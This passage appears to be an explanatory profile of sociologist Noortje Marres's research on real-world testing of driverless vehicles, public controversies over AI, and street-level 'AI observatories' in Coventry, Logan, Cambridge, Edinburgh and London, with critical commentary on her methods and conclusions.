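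She compared British experts on automated vehicles with residents, artists and researchers who live or work in the testbed. The experts concentrated on the vehicle, and some could imagine testing for social aspects only in a simulator. Marres had used a simulator for this herself, but her aim was to get social questions into street trials. She also took people on listening walks through the area, and found that the testing created significant challenges for local communities with no benefit they could see yet. So the answer is "no" in that the testbed doesn't let anybody explore how people might want to travel in future, but "yes" in that it still affects the people who live there.

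Part of the trouble is that residents may not know about the testbed. In a lecture for the National Centre for Research Methods (transcript, NCRM 2024), Marres showed the data-collecting equipment on Holyhead Road in Coventry, which consists of little brown boxes on lampposts and traffic lights. Users of the testbed can get live data from the road through a programming interface, but the testbed is invisible to many of the people walking past.

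*How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025) takes a bleaker view and considers police pilots of facial recognition alongside the vehicle trials. Marres argues that such trials turn society into a testing ground and "dismantle the conditions" for evaluating technology from the standpoint of social life. In 2020 she had treated the exclusion of social life as a fault that better test protocols might correct. Now she thinks that trials can actively harm people's ability to judge a technology. The brown boxes fit this claim quite well, but the Greenwich trial doesn't, because it gave cyclists something to object to and they objected in public.

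The question has become more urgent in Britain since the government announced in June 2025 that it would fast-track trials of driverless vehicles. In *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, Tranter (2025) quotes one of the companies involved as saying London has "seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco". Crossing the road anywhere is generally legal in Britain, so the company was describing ordinary pedestrians as a problem for its cars. Tranter, a former cycling and walking commissioner for the West Midlands, wants the vehicles to adapt to people.

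### Situational analytics

By 2017 people were also filming driverless cars and putting the videos on YouTube. Marres wanted to know whether these videos provided an assessment of the cars from the standpoint of everyday life on the road, which the official trials had failed to provide. In *For a situational analytics*, she describes a pilot study she carried out with colleagues at the University of Siegen in 2017 and 2018.

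The method builds on the sociologist Adele Clarke's situational analysis. Researchers using it map everything that makes a difference to a situation, such as a hospital ward, including people, equipment, ideas and things nobody mentions. Marres adds the online platform to the map. She argues that Clarke assumes the researcher can tell where a situation begins and ends, whereas on YouTube the platform helps determine that.

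The group first watched 15 videos together and wrote on sticky notes what was at stake in each. Company demonstrations tried hardest to show the surroundings, with cyclists, named streets and women in the car, but they were clearly scripted. Amateur test drives, mostly in Teslas, were about the car and how it felt to drive, and one viewer summed them up as "talking to self, in the fog". Videos by bystanders came closest to what Marres was looking for. They showed clumps of people on the pavement and a fenced-off test ground, but the group also noted that "not much happens" and that people didn't notice the vehicle.

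Then they analysed the written descriptions of just over 4,000 videos that people had shared on Twitter. They listed words for different genres, such as "demo" and "test", and for different features. "Traffic light" counted towards the road environment, for example, and "invest" towards business. A program then counted which features appeared with which genres. Descriptions of "test" videos mentioned a proportionally wider range of things in the environment than descriptions of "demo" videos. Marres tentatively concludes that test videos are better at placing the technology in society.

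This is hard to reconcile with the first half of the study, in which the company demonstrations showed more of the surroundings than the amateur test drives did. The two halves used different categories, and an uploader's description may not match the video. The word counts can help identify videos worth watching, but on their own they don't show that anyone in the videos was evaluating anything. Marres acknowledges that the study doesn't settle whether such videos hold anyone to account.

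She has since applied the same approach to the use of AI in social research. In the lecture that NCRM published, she criticises what she calls the delegation model, in which researchers give a language model tasks such as coding interviews and then check how often it agrees with human coders. She objects that people in a conversation are often still negotiating what it is about, and a fixed label hides this.

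Her example is a Twitter debate about Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who left Google after a dispute over a critical paper on language models. Marres's team had labelled part of the debate "research culture", while a topic-detection program grouped words such as "resigned" and "didn't resign". Marres found the difference between the two more informative than any agreement, since whether Gebru had resigned was part of the dispute. This approach works when researchers already know the debate well. Otherwise they need another way to tell an interesting difference from a mistake, and Marres said there isn't necessarily a quick solution.

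### Does AI understand context?

The trials and the videos led Marres to a more general dispute about what a situation is. She set it out in an online conversation with the sociologist Philippe Sormani on 25 May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. *Testing ‘AI’* (Marres and Sormani, 2023) contains an expanded version of the conversation.

The computer scientist Percy Liang said in 2021 that large models develop new capabilities such as "in context learning". The sociologist Harry Collins wrote in 2018 that AI's engagement with the internet had "to some extent" resolved its problem with social context. Marres objects that both define context far too selectively, as what has already occurred in text or images. This definition leaves out bodies, materials and people being in the same place, as well as the new situations that AI itself creates.

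She is a little unfair to both, and neither replies in the paper. In-context learning is a technical term for a model's ability to pick up a new task from instructions or examples in its prompt without retraining. Liang could be right about that without having said anything about how a machine fits into a street. Collins wrote "to some extent", and in the passage she quotes he also says that social abilities would require AI to be fully embedded in communities that speak a language.

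Her objection to what people count as evidence about AI is stronger. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned a hairdresser and passed for a human, and people took this as proof of what AI can do. When users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, they treated it as an ethical problem with how AI was applied. Marres thinks both cases are evidence about AI, because in each one people and machine produced the result together. Developers now concede part of her point by routinely testing how their models respond to hostile users.

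Sormani adds a case from the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. A documentary shows the staff deciding to hide AlphaGo's laptop under the desk, which helped to make the program look like a player. He and Marres disagree about where to start, though a member of the audience told them their differences were minimal. She asks how abilities are spread across the machine, its surroundings and the people present. He would first describe how those people deal with whatever comes up, and he points out that a disrupted street is still a social situation.

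Marres also contrasts situations with the "scenarios" that engineers use to test vehicles. A scenario might be a child on a bike, or a van with a birthday cake falling out of the back. Engineers collect thousands of these and specify each one completely, which removes the uncertainty that defines a situation for Marres. Following the sociologist Erving Goffman, she holds that a situation exists when people can't settle on one answer to the question "what is going on here?"

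AI has improved greatly since that conversation. In 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers through ordinary traffic in several American cities. Language models work with long documents, images and software tools, and as agents they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The fences in Coventry in 2017 are therefore not evidence that such systems can't cope outside a prepared setting.

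Her point about what counts as a situation still holds, because it concerns more than how well the machine performs. She mentions a video, which she heard about from the researcher Jack Stilgoe, of a policeman in San Francisco walking around a badly parked driverless car, with nobody in it to fine and no phone number to call. Better driving would make such scenes rarer, but the policeman would still need a law, or at least a phone number, to know who is responsible. Her Leverhulme fellowship is about this kind of problem, and in *Beyond the Lab* she calls street trials "theatres of accountability", in which road users negotiate who has to answer to whom.

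The point could become impossible to refute, because if a situation is by definition whatever a formal description leaves out, nothing a machine does could count as handling one. To avoid this, Marres would have to say in advance what a vehicle or a model should be able to do when people disagree about what is going on. Marcus Burkhardt, who was in the audience, asked a related question about why the evidence for these problems always comes down to anecdotes about accidents. Marres called the question excellent and said researchers have to work on it by finding methods to study AI as "a situation at scale".

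## What has she found about public disputes over AI, and what is she working on now?

Public arguments over AI tend to focus on one scandal at a time. Marres studied them more broadly in Shaping AI, a three-year project that compared disputes about AI from 2012 to 2022 in the UK, France, Germany and Canada. She led the British team, and Christian Katzenbach of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin led the whole project. National research funders paid €1.7 million for it, according to the University of Warwick's *Shaping 21st Century AI*.

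### What experts found controversial

In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, the British team ran an online consultation. They asked experts in the UK to name the most important disputes about AI of the previous ten years, including any that others had overlooked. The team defined "expert" broadly to include activists, policy makers and artists as well as scientists. Facial recognition came up most often. Respondents also named biased systems, the research culture of big companies and one person, Timnit Gebru.

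Many of the complaints were about how companies build AI rather than a particular use of it. In *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), the University of Warwick team lists opaque models, data that companies took without consent, exploited workers and corporate control over research. In a 2024 article on the consultation, Marres and four colleagues called AI a "super-controversy". The term fits these answers, because arguments about cameras in schools or software in courts kept leading back to the same few problems. The team pointed out that regulators were concentrating on particular uses instead.

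For closer study, the team chose disputes for which respondents had suggested many research publications, and they counted investigative journalism as research. Five went on to a workshop:

- COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict who would reoffend, and which ProPublica reported in 2016 to be racially biased
- the sharing of NHS patient data with Google DeepMind
- "Gaydar", a study whose authors said a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces
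- "Stochastic Parrots", the paper on the dangers of large language models that led to Gebru's dispute with Google
- whether deep learning is enough to produce general AI

Between January and June 2022, the team collected tweets about these disputes and a sixth one, on facial recognition, according to the University of Warwick's *Mapping English-Language AI Research Controversies on Twitter, 2022*. People from the technology industry and activists were especially prominent in the conversations. Policy makers, lawyers and doctors played a large part only in the DeepMind dispute. The team concluded that participation had been diverse but fairly narrow.

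This conclusion partly follows from how they chose the disputes. Disputes with many publications are likely to attract people who read research, and one that ordinary people carried on without any publications would have been unlikely to be chosen.

### Cardboard and plasticine

On 10 March 2023, about 35 people met in London to judge the five disputes. They included civil servants, academics, artists, campaigners from Amnesty and staff of companies such as AstraZeneca. *The Shape-Shifter* (2026), by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, describes the method they designed for the meeting. The researchers wanted to find out how people could move from the AI controversies they have to the ones they need.

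Each table of five to seven people received one dispute and a dossier about it. They judged it on five scales: relevance (minor issue to major harm), participation (experts to public), situatedness (local to global), power (few to many people responsible) and solvability (easy to hard). For each scale, everyone cut a strip of coloured cardboard to the length that matched their view, wrote a reason on it and pushed it onto a nail. The group then agreed on a single thicker strip for each scale. Finally, they used plasticine to model the dispute they would rather have had.

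The group at the DeepMind table couldn't agree on one length for the strip representing participation, because experts had started that dispute and the public had joined only after press reports and court cases. So they stacked two strips of different lengths. At the COMPAS table, someone asked the moderator to cut a strip into small pieces to represent the people excluded from the debate. The finished stack reminded the group of a statue, so they toppled it, as Black Lives Matter protesters had toppled real statues.

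Participants at every table judged that power lay with a few actors. They also advised, among other things, that governments consult the public in the middle of a dispute, because early on the questions are too specialised for most people, and later the two sides have fixed positions.

Gobbo and colleagues deliberately left the scales without numbers or exact definitions, so strip lengths can't be compared between tables. That seems a reasonable trade-off for getting a civil servant and an artist to explain their reasons to each other. A more serious limit is that the team recruited participants from people who had answered the consultation. They were reviewing disputes that they, or people much like them, had nominated, so their agreement about the power of technology companies doesn't independently confirm what the consultation found.

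### The pause letter and the turn to generative AI

The team published their workshop report on 17 April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a temporary pause in AI development. They cite the letter as an example of how a narrow range of industry voices, such as Elon Musk's, had come to dominate the debate. They add that experts had already identified many of the troubling features of generative AI between 2012 and 2022.

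The first point is a little unfair to the letter, which academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The consultation supports the second, since respondents were worried about GPT models in 2021. The team neither backed nor rejected a pause, and took no position on whether AI could cause human extinction. HIIG's conference programme *Shifting AI Controversies* (2023) lists Marres as the moderator of a Berlin panel called "Not my Existential Risk!", though that doesn't necessarily mean she agrees with the title.

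The other three countries also held consultations. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) compare the answers from all four and find two kinds of dispute. In the first kind, which they call "AI frictions", a particular system causes trouble in a particular place, as when image recognition goes wrong in a workplace. The second kind, arguments about generative AI such as ChatGPT, is loosely connected to many topics. They describe the decline of the first kind and the rise of the second as a shift from "deep" to "wide" controversies.

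They think the deep kind is better for democracy, because it usually involves organised communities that can show what they stand to lose. This follows from Marres's thesis, in which a public consists of the people an issue affects. When an issue is supposed to affect everybody in every way, it's hard to say who is entitled to an answer. (In their earlier Twitter study, the British team had treated "wide" conversations as a good sign, but there the word meant that many people had replied to a tweet.)

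The consultations ran from 2021 to 2023, so some respondents answered when ChatGPT was getting heavy news coverage. The shift may therefore partly reflect what was on experts' minds at the time, and it provides little evidence of which disputes have lasted since.

Wide disputes can change policy. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to the alarm of 2023 about "existential threats". Poletti and colleagues could reply that they are concerned with accountability rather than influence. A government that reacts to general alarm doesn't have to answer to any particular group, whereas hospital patients can at least ask what happened to their records.

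### Can a controversy shut people out?

In 2007 Marres explained why public controversies could count as democratic. She and three co-editors, Katzenbach, Anders Kristian Munk and Anna Jobin, were more doubtful in their 2025 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society*. According to Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), they argue that controversies about AI can also limit participation. For example, a dispute can strengthen the authority of experts when people come to accept that only specialists can say what the problem is.

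The introduction's subtitle is "The controversy is not the situation". A loud argument about AI may be a poor guide to what is happening to the people who live with it. The editors want researchers to examine how controversies produce, conceal, mirror or amplify social tensions. The disputes from the London workshop can illustrate all four:

- **Produce:** participants thought that big technology firms may have become less willing to support research on ethical AI because of the Stochastic Parrots dispute.
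- **Conceal:** people can argue for years about whether deep learning will lead to general intelligence without asking where companies got the training data.
- **Mirror:** the argument over COMPAS reflected racial inequality in the United States and the size of its prison population.
- **Amplify:** the DeepMind dispute began with one breach of existing rules on data sharing, and grew into an international argument about private companies' use of public data.

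One dispute can do several of these things at once. Participants noted that engineers could treat COMPAS as a problem of model fit, which conceals the inequality that the dispute mirrors. So the four terms are useful as questions to ask about a dispute, not as a way to sort disputes into types.

Two other articles in the special issue make the editors' doubts more concrete. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *Freezing out*, argue that mainstream news often seems to stress AI's economic promise over its growing downsides, which makes AI a "cold controversy". Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks why people treat AI as a single thing even when they argue about it. She thinks treating it this way encourages further investment. Her argument is a problem for the idea of a super-controversy, because grouping disputes about court software, hospital data and chatbots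 under one name may reinforce the assumption she questions.

*Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, a preprint, makes a sharper criticism. It argues that researchers like Marres still expect legitimate participants to offer a reasoned critique and acquire some expertise, while many people treat AI as one more grievance against those in power. It draws on the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea that very different complaints can unite people against a common enemy. Its evidence is 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube videos from the French news outlet TF1.info, posted between March 2022 and May 2024. AI had only a weak public of its own there compared with subjects such as nuclear power, and commenters mostly attacked elites and institutions.

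The criticism fits the design of Shaping AI quite well, since a consultation of experts and a workshop for professionals will mostly reach people who can explain their objections. The weak public for AI is also consistent with what Poletti and colleagues say about wide controversies.

But YouTube comments are a doubtful sample of public opinion, because they come only from people who chose to comment on a news video, on a platform where it is easy to insult a minister. Marres's old question about whether a researcher is studying society or Google also applies, since Google owns YouTube. And people who are hostile to those in charge may still be arguing about something specific. Residents of Logan, in Australia, resented the company that flew delivery drones over their houses and resented not being asked, but they had clear ideas about what they wanted instead.

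### AI in the Street

In 2024 Marres led AI in the Street, a project in Logan, Coventry, Cambridge, Edinburgh and London. This time most of the participants lived or worked nearby, and the researchers asked them to look for AI in a particular street. In *Reciprocity Deficits*, Taylor, Marres and colleagues (2025) call these exercises "everyday AI observatories" and present them as a form of material participation.

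In Coventry, residents and visitors walked along Holyhead Road, part of the vehicle testbed Marres had already studied, and drew diagrams of what they noticed. One said the equipment on the lampposts was "above our heads, literally" and communicated with somewhere else. Another thought the smart traffic light was "about the cars not people". The road did have signs about speed cameras and number plate recognition, and a poster for the testbed's planning application. A participant complained that such messages only went in one direction, like orders.

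The Cambridge group, made up of local government representatives, examined a busy crossing with disabled people's access in mind. They found that a notice about the AI cameras was fixed to a lamppost at standing eye level, where a wheelchair user couldn't read it. In Edinburgh, researchers led walks along Leith Walk, a long street of shops and flats. They also put a large black box with a screen on the pavement and invited passers-by to write answers to its questions on cards. In London, people mapped real and possible uses of AI at three sites.

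The Logan team collected residents' stories and made a documentary film. Many people at first enjoyed ordering coffee by drone and were pleased that a big company had chosen their fairly poor city. Then the operator, Google's sister company Wing, dropped the small local shops from the service and signed up large chains. One resident said he would rather have had public transport and parks, and mentioned the housing crisis.

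Taylor and colleagues sum up these complaints as a "reciprocity deficit". They draw on Jane Jacobs, who wrote in the 1960s that a city street is safe and pleasant largely because the people on it watch and respond to each other. People filmed by a camera can't look back at whoever sees the pictures. One woman in Edinburgh pointed out that if someone attacked her at a bus stop, nobody would be watching the footage in time to send help.

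*What can AI learn from the street?* (Marres, 2024) also describes people's ideas for better uses of technology, including drones that bring meals to elderly people and live traffic monitoring that could limit the number of cars on commuter roads. These proposals suggest that the participants wanted technology to be used for their benefit and weren't simply hostile to it.

### Visibility and trust

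The project's policy report came out in November 2025. Marres and her partners at Careful Industries, a research and design studio, recommended that the British government add a social and wellbeing strategy, spanning several departments, to its AI policy and give local and regional governments more power to carry it out. They also called for more openness about AI Growth Zones, permanent observatories around the country, and public participation in the design of innovation policy. Marres says in the University of Warwick's *AI innovation missing the mark for local communities* that most people feel AI is "happening to them, not with them". She argues that to earn their trust, AI must be "made visible, discussed openly, and designed with communities".

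The five studies can't show what most people feel, because the researchers recruited small groups, chose streets where they expected to find AI, and used a different method in each city. Taylor and colleagues are more careful than the press release, saying that street projects like these aren't meant to produce general claims about a population.

There is also some doubt about how much of this was about AI. After a workshop on the project, Davies (2026) noted in *AI in the street* that people mostly encounter AI through proxies, such as a camera or a car. In Edinburgh, participants talked about loyalty cards and card readers, and one thought the advertising company used the camera pointing at a billboard only to check whether the screen had failed. At an event in September 2024, Miriam Levin of the think tank Demos compared the problem to the rows over low-traffic neighbourhoods, in which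 residents distrust the council and no AI is involved.

Taylor and colleagues attribute the vagueness partly to equipment that is indifferent to human presence, as well as to people's lack of knowledge. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because engineers also put boxes high on lampposts for ordinary reasons, such as better reception and less vandalism. Sewers are just as hidden, and few people feel left out by them. The complaint is more convincing where people could name a decision that went against them, as the shopkeepers in Logan could.

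It isn't clear that visibility leads to trust either. The researchers found that residents became more curious, confident and vocal once they started looking for AI, which is a good result but doesn't show that they trusted AI more. Someone who learns exactly what a camera does may trust it less, and with good reason. Marres's case for participation doesn't depend on it increasing trust, because she argued earlier that officials who exclude the people affected will misunderstand the problem. Sam Nutt, who works on technology for London's councils, made a similar point at another of the September events. He said councils should start with the outcome they want and talk to residents, who sometimes have well-founded concerns.

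### Current work

The observatories are now the model for new projects on how British cities govern AI, according to the University of Warwick's *AI in the street*. Besides her chair at Warwick, Marres is a visiting professor at the University of Siegen's Centre for Media of Cooperation and an external faculty member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Amsterdam. The International Panel on the Information Environment, an organisation of researchers, describes her in its profile as a sociologist currently studying technology testing outside the laboratory.

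Her newest collaboration is in metascience, the study of how research works and who pays for it. She is working with Jack Stilgoe and Cian O'Donovan of University College London, Tommaso Ciarli of the United Nations University and Ismael Rafols of the Universitat Politècnica de València. Their *New maps of AI research* proposes to map which problems AI research addresses and which it neglects, which disciplines are missing, and which funders, countries, universities and firms dominate. The five also convened a panel, *Critical metascience*, for the 2026 conference of the European Association for the Study of Science and Technology.

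This brings Marres back to the mapping she began with Rogers in 1999, but she is now mapping research instead of websites. It could test the complaint from the London workshop that a few companies control the direction of AI. A map made from publications would have a large gap, though, because the leading companies leave much of their most advanced work unpublished.
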